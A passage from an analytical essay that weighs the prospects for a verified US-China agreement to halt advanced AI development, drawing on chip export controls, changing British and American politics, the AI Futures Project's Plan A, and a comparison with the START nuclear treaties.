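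Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. The United States is ahead, he says, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. That may be the worst position for reaching an agreement, because China would have little to lose from a halt if it were hopelessly behind, and neither country would have to give up a lead if they were level.

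The chip controls make both sides warier. They may give China a reason to negotiate by making it harder to catch up, but they also encourage it to build its own chip industry, which would weaken other chip-making countries' power to enforce an agreement. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, as it tried to make its own. He also thought its chip makers were probably many years behind. An American official who believes that has little reason to hurry or offer concessions.

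Optimists can point out that the politics are changing quickly. Burnham initially needed persuading to appoint a minister for AI. Four months after taking office, he was planning a global compact and had decided to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. In the United States, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump's party also lost ground in the midterm elections. A future American government could take a very different position, although China would have to believe that the government after that one would keep the agreement.

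The most detailed optimistic proposal is Plan A, written by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which calls for a verified deal between the United States and China. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* makes clear that this deal is what the group thinks should happen. The plan shows that a deal is conceivable and gives negotiators a starting point, but it doesn't show that either government is likely to sign.

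Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, compares an AI treaty to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), in which Washington and Moscow agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging because the two sides were enemies and still let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. But they could tolerate small violations because neither could win a nuclear war by hiding a few extra warheads, whereas a small hidden lead in AGI might be decisive. Russia also suspended its participation in the last of these treaties, New START, in 2023, after relations collapsed over Ukraine.

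The pessimists have better evidence about what governments want now. No government of a leading AI power has proposed to stop training more capable models, and the G20 is about to adopt principles that favor continued development. The optimists' strongest argument is that governments could change their minds faster than most forecasters expect, as Britain's has begun to do. But Britain has no lead in frontier AI to give up. The United States or China would give up much more by making the same change, and would have to make it early enough to leave time for negotiations and inspections.
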